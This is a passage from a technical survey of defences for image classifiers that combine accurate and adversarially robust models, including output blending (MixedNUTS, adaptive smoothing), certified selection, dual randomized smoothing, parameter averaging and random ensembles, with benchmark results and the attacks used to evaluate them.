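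To get around this, Bai and colleagues built a differentiable substitute for the blend. It mixes the standard model's ordinary softmax probabilities with a weighted average of the robust model's probabilities, 90% original and 10% transformed. The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack follow the substitute's gradient, but a perturbation counts as a success only if it fools the real blend. This attack produced the robust accuracies in the table. A variant computes the loss from the real blend's output and uses the substitute only for the gradient. It runs on unmodified attack software but is slightly weaker, leaving accuracies of 70.08%, 41.91% and 58.62%.

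The main evidence that the attack works is that the gradient-free Square Attack broke no image that the other attacks had missed. When Bai and colleagues removed the robust model's original probabilities from the substitute, measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, and Square Attack broke 12 images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. The check can therefore detect masking that raises measured accuracy by about one percentage point.

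Some doubt remains because the advantage is small. The loss of robustness on CIFAR-100 is only 0.87 points, so an attack that broke another 1% of images would more than double it. The 90% share was fixed in advance, not tuned to maximize the attack's strength. Attacking the transformed model also produced smaller margins, so an attack that reduced that margin while pushing the standard model towards the robust model's runner-up class might be stronger.

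Each blend was also tested at only one attack budget, which Scionis and colleagues criticise because it can make a failed attack look like robustness. The choice of budget matters more than usual for MixedNUTS because its constants and mixing weight all come from an attack at that budget. A larger budget would push more correct answers below the threshold.

### Whether the certificates carry over

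Bai and colleagues state that the certificates for plain blends also apply to MixedNUTS, but they report no certified radii for it. The margin lemma does apply, because it requires only that both models output probabilities. However, a radius calculated for the original robust model does not carry over, since the transformation changes both the margins and how quickly they can shrink.

At the CIFAR-10 settings, for example, if a class has a normalized logit of 2.2, its transformed logit changes about 19 times as fast. Normalization can add to the problem, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small changes when the logits are nearly equal. In the earlier example, a margin of 0.6 and Lipschitz constants of 1 gave a certified radius of 0.175 at α = 0.8. If the transformation raises the margin to 0.95 and allows a threshold of 0.01, but multiplies the Lipschitz constants by ten,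 the radius falls to 0.047.

When the transformation worsens the Lipschitz bound, the blend is not necessarily easier to attack. The transformation doesn't change the robust model's predicted class, so the distance to that model's decision boundary stays the same.

If the robust model is built by randomized smoothing, it matters whether the transformation comes before or after the averaging. If it comes before, each noisy copy of the image still yields probabilities between 0 and 1, so the smoothing formulas hold with the same σ once the certifier has recomputed the two highest averages. With α = 0.986, the sharper radius would be only 0.018σ below the unblended one, compared with 0.32σ at α = 0.8. But the constants would need refitting to the averaged outputs, and averaging might narrow the widened gap again, which would require a lower α.

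If the transformation comes after the averaging, the result is no longer a smoothed function and the formulas do not apply. A certifier could still bound how much each smoothed probability can change within a given distance, then find the smallest transformed margin those bounds allow.

### Standing on RobustBench

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank downloadable models by robust accuracy. As of February 2026, MixedNUTS was sixth on CIFAR-10, third on CIFAR-100 and fourth on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was the highest of the robust ImageNet models, and on both CIFAR datasets only other blends from the same group matched or exceeded it.

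To guard against gradient masking, the RobustBench leaderboard accepts only defences whose gradients are generally non-zero. MixedNUTS meets this rule through its robust half, but its standard half has no useful gradient, so its score depends on a specially adapted attack that its own designers supplied. An older copy of the leaderboard, reproduced in Carlini's *Initial Query*, has a note attributing MixedNUTS's 69.71% on CIFAR-10 to the original evaluation. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit lower figures, and anyone can try because Bai and colleagues have released their code and standard models. The listed accuracies are still those that Bai and colleagues reported.

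MeanSparse, which also modifies a finished robust network, supplied the most robust model on all three benchmarks in Bunzel's comparison. Croce and colleagues now list the same models at 73.10%, 42.25% and 58.92% robust accuracy, between two and just over three points lower, presumably because of adaptive attacks. These figures are slightly below those of ordinary robust networks with the same architectures, so the apparent gain from MeanSparse has disappeared. A similar correction would matter less for MixedNUTS, which has already been tested with an adaptive attack and is not claimed to improve robustness, but a drop of two or three points would still make its trade-off much less attractive.

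General-purpose attacks have also improved. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that broke more images than AutoAttack on every CIFAR-100 and ImageNet model in its comparison. One of these models was a robust Swin-L from the same work as the Swin-L that forms the robust half of the ImageNet blend. If AutoAttack overestimates that half's robustness, it probably overestimates the blend's too, because the blend depends on that half for almost all its correct answers under attack.

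Newer robust models can also improve the blend. The top CIFAR-10 entry in the list, a WideResNet-94-16, has 73.71% robust accuracy, 2.64 percentage points more than the robust model Bai and colleagues used. Replacing their model would take one new attack run and another grid search.

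## Letting the mixing weight depend on the input

Most of the blends described so far use one mixing weight, α, for every input. The robust model's weight should be low on unaltered images, where the standard model is more accurate, and high on images altered to mislead the standard model. A constant α can't do both, but a function α(x) could give each image its own weight. Bai and colleagues built such a function in their adaptive smoothing paper.

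The standard model sometimes classifies attacked images more accurately than the robust one. Bai and colleagues ran twenty-step PGD against fixed blends of two ResNet-18s, varying the robust model's weight α, and tested each model alone on the resulting images. The robust model did better when α was at most 0.9967, and the standard model did better above that. At such a high α, the attack is in effect aimed at the robust model alone, which does little harm to the standard one. The best weight therefore depends on which model the attack targets as well as on whether there is an attack.

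### A selector that knows the true label

Bai and colleagues prove that, under the mild assumption that no point lies within ε of two images with different labels, some function α(x) makes the blend classify a perturbed image correctly whenever at least one of its two models does. Such a blend would have at least the standard model's clean accuracy and at least the robust model's accuracy under attack.

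The proof consists of writing the function down:

α(x + δ) = 0 if the standard model is right at x + δ, and 1 otherwise.

The blend copies the standard model when that model is right and the robust model when it is wrong. The separation assumption ensures that every perturbed image has only one possible true label, so the mixing weight is well defined. The theorem shows that a perfect selector is possible, but it gives no way to build one, because computing the weight requires the true label, which the classifier is supposed to find.

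With two classes, a perfect selector would make the robust model unnecessary, because whenever α(x) was 1, the standard model would be wrong and the other class would be correct. Finding the selector is therefore exactly as hard as finding a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, whose existence already follows from the same separation assumption. With more classes, the selector would still have to detect the standard model's mistakes under attack.

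α(x) can be useful even if it falls well short of this ideal. A constant weight already improves the trade-off, so a learned function only has to shift the weight in the right direction often enough.

### The mixing network

In adaptive smoothing, a third neural network computes α(x). Its design comes from a detector that Metzen and colleagues published in 2017 to separate attacked images from clean ones. The network is based on a ResNet-18 and ends in a sigmoid function, which keeps the output between 0 and 1. Its inputs are intermediate features from the standard and robust models, taken from each model's first convolutional layer and the second of its four main blocks. The original detector took features from one classifier at one depth. Bai and colleagues added the second depth because an attacker can make an image's features at a single layer imitate those of another image.

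Both classifiers stay frozen while the mixing network trains. The loss for each training image is

c₁·CE + c₂·BCE + c₃·CE·BCE.

CE is the blend's cross-entropy loss on the true class. BCE is the binary cross-entropy between α(x) and a target of 0 or 1 that indicates which model should have priority on that image.

Neither loss is enough on its own. The robust ResNet-18 overfits, so attacks seldom succeed against it on training images, and with CE alone the mixing network would not learn to switch to the standard model when attacks do succeed. BCE gives every image equal importance, even where both models are right and the mixing weight hardly matters.

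The product term deals with the second problem. The best of twelve settings was c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1.5 and c₃ = 0.2, which multiplies each image's BCE by 1.5 + 0.2·CE. This factor is 1.51 when the blend gives the true class a probability of 0.95 and 1.96 when the probability is 0.10, so an error in the mixing weight adds more to the loss on images the blend gets wrong.

This comparison of settings also shows most directly how much a variable weight helps. Bai and colleagues shifted the output of each trained network until the blend had 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, then attacked the blend with twenty-step PGD. The constant-weight blend of the same models had 52.6% accuracy under attack. The adaptive blends had between 52.8% and 55.1%, and rescaling the sigmoid's input raised the best figure to 55.7%. A well-trained mixing network therefore added about three percentage points of accuracy under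 attack, although this attack tends to overstate robustness.

The training images include attacked ones, and the attacks target the mixing network too. The attack objective includes a randomly weighted term that favors a lower α, which would give the standard model more weight. The attack budget and number of steps also vary at random so that the network doesn't overfit to one kind of perturbation.

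### Accuracy under four attacks

Bai and colleagues used four attacks of increasing difficulty in their evaluation. The first is twenty-step PGD that follows the gradients of the two classifiers but not the mixing network's. The second is PGD with the full gradient, and the third is AutoAttack, also with the full gradient. The fourth adds a loss to AutoAttack that pushes α down. They trained one mixing network against each of the first three attacks and tested each network against all four. For the third, they trained on only AutoAttack's two PGD versions, because FAB and Square Attack are slow, but used all four components in testing.

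The CIFAR-10 blends pair a standard ResNet-18 (95.28% clean accuracy) with a TRADES network, and the CIFAR-100 blends pair a ResNet-152 (91.38%) with a large robust WideResNet.

| | Clean | PGD, partial gradient | PGD, full gradient | AutoAttack | AutoAttack that also lowers α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Robust model alone | 84.92 | – | 57.16 | 53.09 | – |
| Trained on PGD, partial gradient | 92.05 | 57.22 | 56.63 | 40.04 | 39.85 |
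| Trained on PGD, full gradient | 92.07 | 57.25 | 57.09 | 40.02 | 39.70 |
| Trained on AutoAttack | 91.51 | 56.30 | 56.29 | 42.78 | 42.66 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Robust model alone | 69.17 | – | 40.86 | 36.98 | – |
| Trained on PGD, partial gradient | 83.99 | 40.04 | 30.59 | 23.54 | 23.78 |
| Trained on PGD, full gradient | 83.96 | 39.80 | 34.48 | 26.37 | 26.17 |
| Trained on AutoAttack | 80.90 | 39.26 | 38.92 | 32.94 | 32.80 |

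On CIFAR-10, the blend reduces the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but does not remove it. The blend matches the robust model's accuracy under PGD and has seven points more clean accuracy. Switching the attack from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of blends trained on PGD by about 17 points, compared with four points for the robust model alone. Training on AutoAttack recovers less than three of those 17 points. The best blend still gives up about ten points of robust accuracy for 6.6 points of clean accuracy, which is far better than a straight line between the two models.

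On CIFAR-100, a mixing network trained on attacks that don't use its gradient loses more than nine points of accuracy when PGD can use that gradient. Training the network on AutoAttack closes most of this gap. Out of 10,000 images, the resulting blend classifies 1,173 more correctly than the robust model does when the images are clean, and 404 fewer under AutoAttack.

The attack that also lowers α changes the results by at most about 0.3 points. In one case, accuracy is higher under this attack than under plain AutoAttack, so it misses some perturbations that AutoAttack finds. Counting an image as correct only if both attacks fail on it would give somewhat lower accuracy.

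For their main results, Bai and colleagues used stronger models and restricted α(x) to a narrow range at test time. During training, they let α(x) take any value from 0 to 1 so that the attacks could exploit the mixing network as much as possible.

| | Robust model, clean / AutoAttack | Adaptive blend, clean / AutoAttack | Range of α(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25 / 70.69 | 95.23 / 68.06 | 0.96 to 1 |
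| CIFAR-100, stronger robust model | 75.22 / 42.67 | 85.21 / 38.72 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, weaker robust model | 69.17 / 36.98 | 80.18 / 35.15 | 0.815 to 0.915 |

At submission, the blend with 38.72% robust accuracy ranked second on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, behind the robust classifier it contains, and had ten points more clean accuracy than any other listed model. The blend in the last row uses the same two classifiers as the earlier CIFAR-100 experiments. It has 2.2 points more accuracy under AutoAttack than the best blend from those experiments and only 0.7 points less clean accuracy, probably because of the narrower range and a rescaling of the two models' logits.

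The later MixedNUTS results suggest that much of this gain is possible without a variable weight. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS had almost the same clean accuracy as the adaptive blend and 1.65 points more under AutoAttack, although its robust classifier was slightly stronger. On CIFAR-100, where the two methods used classifiers with the same accuracies, the version of MixedNUTS tuned on 100 images was about level with the adaptive blend on both measures in a 1,000-image test. Reshaping the robust model's confidence and then using a single weight therefore works roughly as well, without adding a third network that an attacker could target.

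### The case against detectors

A mixing network does much the same job as a detector of adversarial inputs, and such detectors have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all ten. Six were much weaker than their designers had believed, even against attackers who did not know a detector was in use. Against attackers who knew about it, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

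Their attack on one of these detectors shows why knowing the defence helps so much. The detector was a separate network that gave a positive score to images it judged to be attacked. On MNIST it caught 98% of perturbations aimed only at the classifier. Carlini and Wagner then joined the two networks into one classifier with an extra class for "attacked". They defined that class's score as

(detector score + 1) × (the classifier's highest logit),

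so that it came out on top exactly when the detector score was positive. Any perturbation that makes the joint classifier choose an ordinary class must therefore fool both networks at once. An ordinary attack on this joint classifier succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than an undefended network required. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%.

The detector by Metzen and colleagues, on which the mixing network is based, was among the ten. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a simultaneous attack can bring its detection rate close to zero. They reply that detectors work against the kinds of attack they were trained on, so training on sufficiently varied attacks, including ones aimed at the detector, should cover much of what an attacker can do. They also note that the mixing network has extra features from the second classifier, and that the blend works even with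 a constant weight.

The results only partly support the first point in this reply. Training on AutoAttack made the mixing network much harder to fool with AutoAttack. But networks trained on PGD did badly against AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 the blends that used them fell more than ten points below the robust model alone. A new kind of attack could do the same to a network trained on AutoAttack. Carlini and Wagner also found that the choice of loss function largely decides whether an attack on a detector succeeds, and that the obvious choice often makes the detector look much stronger than it is, so adding one term to AutoAttack is a limited test.

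The blend's tolerance of a bad weight is the stronger defence. If a detector fails, the attacked image reaches an unprotected classifier. A mixing network restricted to weights between 0.96 and 1 can give the standard model at most 4% of the weight, so even an attacker who controls the network completely has to reduce the robust model's margin to a few hundredths to change a correct answer.

### What a narrow range guarantees

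The lower limit of the range makes a certificate possible because, by the margin lemma, a margin large enough at the lowest permitted weight is large enough at every higher one. After logit rescaling, the CIFAR-10 blend needs a margin of only 0.042 throughout the ball, and the two CIFAR-100 blends, with lower limits of 0.84 and 0.815, need margins of 0.19 and 0.23.

If the robust classifier were a randomized smoothing model with noise level σ, the sharper radius would shrink by about 0.05σ when the lower limit on the mixing weight is 0.96, by 0.24σ when it is 0.84, and by 0.29σ when it is 0.815. For the adversarially trained networks actually used, the guarantee remains conditional.

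The range of weights also limits how much the mixing network can help. On CIFAR-10, the choice of weight can matter only when the robust model's top class leads another by less than 0.042. On such images, a weight of 0.96 lets the standard model correct the robust model's mistake if the image is clean, and a weight near 1 preserves the robust model's correct answer if the image has been attacked.

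This variation does not strengthen the certificate, which is the same as for a blend with a constant weight of 0.96. A stronger certificate would require a proof that α(x) stays high around a particular image. For example, if α(x) provably stayed above 0.99 throughout the ball, the required margin there would drop to 0.010.

### Certified selection between two networks

Such a proof is easier when the weight can only be 0 or 1, so that each input goes to one network or the other. *Certify or Predict* (Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) took this approach before adaptive smoothing. It combines an accurate core network with a smaller one trained to be certifiable, and uses a selection mechanism to choose between them. The core network does not need retraining.

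A certificate at x then requires proof that the selector sends every point in the ball to the certified network and that this network gives the same answer at all of them. Deterministic methods provide both proofs by bounding each network's outputs over the whole ball. Because the standard network is not used anywhere in the ball, the certified network needs only a positive margin, with no higher threshold to meet. The drawback is that the selector can be uncertain near its decision boundary, and inputs there lose their certificate.

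The code released with the paper, eth-sri's *ACE*, offers two kinds of selector. One is a separate network, which the documentation suggests initialising from the certified network. The other computes the entropy of the certified network's output, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, and uses that network's prediction only if the entropy is below a chosen threshold. The documentation recommends against certifying the core network, because it is usually too large and wasn't trained to be certifiable. Inputs sent to the core network therefore get an accurate answer but no robustness guarantee.

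On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, Mueller and colleagues reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. Earlier certified methods lost much more clean accuracy for similar guarantees. A follow-up, *Robust and Accurate* (2022), replaces the deterministic proofs with randomized smoothing, so the approach can be used on ImageNet. The balance between accuracy and robustness can still be adjusted after training, as in a blend.

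### Choosing a noise level for each image

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, apply certified selection to a different choice, the noise level σ in randomized smoothing. The σ that gives the largest certified radius differs from image to image. Letting σ vary freely would invalidate the certificate, because the original and the perturbed image might then go through differently smoothed classifiers. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant within the certified ball. They also formalized the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

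A second smoothed model, the router, chooses σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Its own certificate gives a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change, and the classifier's certificate at the chosen noise level gives a radius R_c. The final radius is

min(R_σ, R_c).

If the router's choice is certified to 0.6 and the classifier's answer to 0.9, the prediction is certified to 0.6. Each certificate may fail with a small probability, and the two probabilities add. Sun and colleagues allow 0.05% for each, for a total of 0.1%.

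Training the router requires each training image's certified radius at every noise level on the list, computed with only 100 noisy copies to save time. The training targets are soft, giving each level a share that grows with its radius. They therefore distinguish an image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, where one level is clearly best, from an image with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, where a wrong choice lowers the radius by only 0.1. Each noise level can also have its own classifier, in which case the router selects among certified experts.

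The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. Multiscale is an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that tries several noise levels in turn.

| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 |
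| Dual smoothing, same classifier | 68.34 | 41.28 | 19.85 | 7.62 | 3.54 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.51 | 39.15 | 21.33 | 11.40 | 5.31 |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 70.53 | 45.27 | 24.68 | 12.46 | 6.65 |

With fine-tuning, dual smoothing certifies more images than Multiscale at every radius in the table except zero. As Sun and colleagues stress, it performs well at both small and large radii, which no fixed noise level does. But a user who cares about one particular radius can usually do better with a fixed level. Without fine-tuning, the dual model certifies fewer images than the σ = 0.5 model at every radius up to 1.5. Even with fine-tuning, it certifies fewer at radii of 1.0 and below, although the fixed-noise models had no fine-tuning.

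The ImageNet results are less favourable. The fine-tuned dual model certifies 74.0% of images at radius 0, 60.6% at 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 33.6% at 1.5. A fixed σ of 0.5 certifies more at each of these radii (74.4%, 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%). At radius 2.0, the dual model certifies 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1 and 25.2% for Multiscale.

The router probably causes much of this loss. Its noise has to be at least as strong as the highest level on the list to avoid limiting the final radius, so it has to work from very noisy copies of even easy images. Its mistakes lower accuracy, and the final radius is always the smaller of the router's and the classifier's. The router also increases the average time per certificate by about 60%, from 14.07 to 22.58 seconds on one graphics processor.

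Dual smoothing never sends an input to an unprotected model, whereas the core network in *Certify or Predict* has no certificate. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43, so a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers the whole ℓ∞ budget used in *Certify or Predict*. At that radius, the fine-tuned dual model certifies at least 45.27% of images, compared with 27.5% for *Certify or Predict*, but its clean accuracy is about 20 points lower. The model with a fixed σ of 0.25 certifies at least 57.02%, and its clean accuracy is only about 3.5 points lower than that of *Certify or Predict*. This model relies on a large pretrained classifier, a diffusion model that removes noise from each copy, and thousands of runs per image, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Even so, using a better certified model has helped more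 on this benchmark than selecting between an accurate network and a weaker certified one.

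## Averaging weights or choosing a model at random instead

Researchers also speak of interpolating two models when they average the networks' parameters, or when they pick one network at random for each query. From the same two models and the same α, the three operations produce different classifiers:

- **Averaging outputs:** both networks classify the input, and the blend averages their class probabilities.
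- **Averaging parameters:** one new network classifies the input. Its parameters are θ = (1 − α)·θ_standard + α·θ_robust.
- **Random choice:** a random draw sends the input to the robust model with probability α, and otherwise to the standard one.

### Why the starting point matters

The formula averages the parameters position by position, so both networks need the same architecture. A shared architecture is not enough, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary.

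A network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which is simply x, and classify inputs by the sign of the output. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order also computes x. Averaging their parameters, with weight α on the second network, gives a network that computes (1 − 2α)²·x. At α = 0.25 the output is x/4, and at α = 0.5 it is zero for every input, so the averaged network cannot distinguish the classes even though the two original networks compute the same function.

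Such a drop in accuracy between two good networks is called a barrier. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) attributes much of it to the ordering problem. The paper connected adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks by a curve through parameter space, with every point on the curve trained against PGD. Without alignment, both clean and robust accuracy fell along the curve. Matching the two networks' units first greatly reduced the barrier.

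Robust accuracy can also collapse where clean accuracy does not. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, joined a standard and an adversarially trained network by the curve

(1 − t)²·θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θₘ + t²·θ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images sets the middle point θₘ. The loss on clean images had no barrier, but the loss under ten-step PGD rose to a hill between the two ends. Two adversarially trained networks had the same problem, with less robust networks between them. The height of the hill closely followed how sharply the loss curved around the input, which clean accuracy does not reveal.

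Adversarially training the path itself can help. Zhao and colleagues found robust paths between adversarially trained networks this way, and *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) does the same for networks trained against different norms. But this loses the main convenience of combining finished models, which is that they need no further training. The usual alternative is to start both networks from the same parameters and fine-tune them separately, so that their units still correspond. Bai and colleagues consider this need for a common architecture and initialization a restriction that output averaging avoids.

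### Soups of robust models

A model soup is a weighted average of the parameters of several fine-tuned networks. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) made soups from networks with different kinds of robustness. They trained one network against ℓ∞ attacks, then fine-tuned copies of it against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks (ℓ1 measures the total size of all changes) or on unaltered images. On ImageNet, shifting the weighting from the original robust network towards the copy fine-tuned on unaltered images smoothly traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

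On CIFAR-10, they also looked for soups that resist attacks in all three norms. The best one classified 42.0% of images correctly under every attack, compared with 47.2% for a network trained against all three at once. The soup needed no joint training, and its weights could still be changed afterwards. Some soups were more robust in one norm than the network specialised for it. When they mixed the ℓ∞ network with its ℓ2 copy, ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 was highest with 90% of the weight on the ℓ∞ network. On ImageNet it was highest with more than 100%, which means subtracting part of the ℓ2 network.

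Croce and colleagues compared soups against averaged outputs on ImageNet and seven variants of it, including sketches, corrupted photographs and images with misleading textures. The soups combined four networks: the ℓ∞ network and its three fine-tuned copies. Accuracies are in per cent.

| | Network runs per prediction | ImageNet | Mean of all eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1 | 82.64 | 55.84 |
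| ℓ∞-robust network | 1 | 76.88 | 56.09 |
| Averaged outputs of these two | 2 | 82.86 | 58.99 |
| Averaged outputs of the four soup networks | 4 | 81.31 | 60.02 |
| One soup for all datasets | 1 | 82.49 | 59.46 |
| A separate soup for each dataset | 1 | 82.29 | 64.24 |

A single soup roughly matches averaged outputs with a half or a quarter of the computation. The last row is less comparable, because each soup was chosen using 1,000 labelled images from the dataset it was tested on. None of these images were adversarial, so the table gives little evidence about whether averaging weights or averaging outputs keeps more robust accuracy.

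The shared starting point also limits how accurate a soup can be. Short adversarial fine-tuning of a standard network does not work well, so the soup's standard member has to be a fine-tuned copy of the robust network, whereas an output blend can use a standard network trained separately.

Work on vision-language models has moved towards choosing which layers to change. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) starts from CLIP, a network that matches images to text, and replaces its modules one after another with those of a copy adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. This is substitution, with a mixing weight of 0 or 1 for each module. Replacing the early layers raised robustness on ImageNet and lowered clean accuracy. On data from an unseen distribution, both kinds of accuracy gradually declined as more layers were replaced, apparently because the fine-tuning had overfitted to ImageNet. The recommendation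 is to change only the shallow layers. A single α for the whole network may therefore be a poor choice, as it moves the deep layers just as far as the shallow ones. (Other methods mix parameters during training, as in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025).)

### Why the margin lemma does not apply

The margin lemma holds because the standard model can reduce the blend's lead by at most 1 − α. No such limit holds when the parameters are averaged, because their effects combine through the network's nonlinear layers. In the two-unit example, both networks can classify every point in a ball correctly by a wide margin, while the equal average of their parameters gives a network that scores every input zero.

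Averaging the weights of two networks produces a new function, so a certificate for either original network does not apply to it. Randomized smoothing can still certify the averaged network, because its theorem holds for any base classifier, but each new α requires thousands more noisy runs. When the outputs are blended instead and the robust classifier is smoothed, one set of runs is enough for every α.

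### The case for random choice

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treated robustness as a game between a defender who picks a classifier and an attacker who picks perturbations. The attacker incurs a small penalty λ for each input altered. They proved that for two-class problems, this game has no equilibrium in which both sides play a fixed strategy. Whenever the defender adapts to an attack, a different attack becomes the best one.

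They then proved that a random mixture can beat any fixed classifier. The defender uses the original classifier with probability α and otherwise uses a second one, chosen as the best response to the optimal attack on the first. An attack that fools just one of the two succeeds only when the defender uses that one.

The proof requires α to be larger than both λ and 1 − λ. Suppose λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8. An attack that fools only the second classifier succeeds 20% of the time, which is too little to justify a penalty of 0.3, so the attacker does not perturb those inputs. But the usual definition of robust accuracy includes no penalty for attacking. As λ approaches zero, the permitted range of α shrinks to nothing, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the accuracy that benchmarks measure.

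The experimental results nevertheless looked strong. Pinot and colleagues adversarially trained one network, trained a second on perturbed images that fooled the first, and chose the second at random 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to random choice, compared with 42% for the first network alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. They warned that the method had no robustness certificate and that better attacks always appear.

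### How the usual attack overestimated it

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) introduced a better attack. It showed that adapted PGD is flawed because it follows the gradient of the two models' average loss, which can lead to a perturbation that fools neither model.

Suppose two linear classifiers score an input (x₁, x₂) as x₁ and x₂ respectively, and each is right when its score is positive. The input is (0.8, 0.8) and the ℓ2 budget is 1. Lowering x₁ by 1 fools the first classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time if each classifier is equally likely to be chosen. The average loss is highest when both scores fall by 0.71, to about 0.09, which leaves both classifiers right. An attack that maximises the average loss therefore fails, and more steps or restarts cannot fix it.

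Their own attack, ARC, takes the models in turn, starting with the most probable. It pushes the input towards each model's nearest decision boundary and keeps the change if the expected accuracy does not rise. They retrained the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues with five architectures on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-20, the mixture's accuracy was 61.10% under adapted PGD and 40.71% under ARC, while the adversarially trained network alone had 45.66% under PGD. For all five architectures, the mixture was less robust than its first network, and the best policy was to choose that network every time.

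Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out exactly when random choice between two models helps. Let e₁ and e₂ be the models' error rates under attack. Let s be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same perturbation. Random choice is more robust than the better model only if

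s > |e₁ − e₂|,

and the best probability is then always 1/2. Otherwise the better model should be used alone.

This condition is hard to meet with a standard model, whose error rate under attack is close to 1. The share s cannot exceed the robust model's error rate e, so the condition requires e > 1 − e. If the robust model keeps more than 50% accuracy under attack, no random mixture with a standard model that always fails under attack can improve on it.

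Random choice works better between models of similar robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four ResNet-18s in sequence, each against attacks on the mixture so far. Choosing among them at random gave 52.13% accuracy under the ARC attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.72% for a single adversarially trained network. Averaging four networks' outputs gave 52.15% and 1.5 points more clean accuracy, but took four times the computation per prediction.

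### Random choice compared with averaged outputs

A standard and a robust model are combined to gain clean accuracy, so the comparison has to include both kinds of accuracy. The three-class example from earlier, in which the attacked standard model is certain of a wrong class and the robust model is right by a margin of 0.50, shows how the operations differ. On a test set made up of such images, the robust accuracies would be:

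| Mixing weight α | Averaged outputs | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 70% |

Averaging uses the robust model's confidence, which random choice ignores. At a given α, averaging is sure to keep more of the robust model's correct answers if more than a fraction α of those answers have margins above the threshold.

Choosing between the two models at random gives a clean accuracy equal to the weighted average of theirs, and a robust accuracy equal to or above the weighted average. The constant-weight blend of a standard and a TRADES network, tuned to 90% clean accuracy, had 52.6% accuracy under PGD attack. Random choice reaches the same clean accuracy by using the TRADES network 51% of the time. Its robust accuracy is then about 29%, the weighted average, if one perturbation can fool both networks wherever the TRADES network is vulnerable. It rises to about 50%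 if no perturbation fools both, which is still below the blend's 52.6%.

Averaging can also do worse than either model. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two linear classifiers, whose scores are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The inputs (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) both belong to the positive class. Each classifier gets one input right with a score of 1 and the other wrong with a score of −3. Choosing a classifier at random is therefore right half the time, even against small perturbations. The average score is −1 on both inputs, so averaging gets both wrong. Averaging softmax probabilities also fails, because the true class gets 0.88 from one model and almost 0 from the other, which averages to 0.44. Both models are more confident when wrong than when right, the reverse of the pattern that makes a blend work.

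An attacker may be able to exploit random choice by trying again. If the robust model answers 70% of queries and the standard model is wrong on the attacked image, ten independent attempts produce at least one wrong answer 97% of the time. A majority vote over many draws removes the randomness, but for any α above 1/2 it just returns the robust model's answer.

### Cost, adjustability and certificates

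| | Averaged outputs | Averaged parameters | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per prediction | One run of each model | One run | One run |
| Requirements | Same classes | Same architecture, usually a shared starting point | Same classes, and a draw the attacker cannot predict or influence |
| Changing α | At any time, even for a single query | Requires computing a new network | At any time, even for a single query |
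| What the robust model's certificate guarantees | Its answer, within a smaller radius | Nothing | Its answer with probability at least α, within the full radius |

Averaging parameters is most attractive when running a second network takes too much computation and both networks can be trained from the same starting point. It would save the most on ImageNet, where the second network doubled MixedNUTS's computation. Choosing a model at random also requires running only one network per input, but both must stay in memory. If attacks can always fool the standard model, random choice also loses much of the robust accuracy that averaging outputs can keep.

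## A pair of mixture-of-experts models and its certified bound

A mixture of experts, like a random mixture, runs only some of its networks on each input, but a trained router selects them. Zhang and colleagues blend two such models as (1 − α)·F_S + α·F_R, where F_S is trained on unaltered images and F_R is trained to resist attack.

The robust model in the pair needs its own training method because ordinary adversarial training works badly on a mixture of experts. Its certified radius must also account for perturbations that change which expert the router selects.

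### Router, experts and top-1 routing

Each expert fᵢ is a complete classifier. The router gives it a weight aᵢ(x) that depends on the input, with all weights non-negative and summing to 1, and the output is

F(x) = Σ aᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x).

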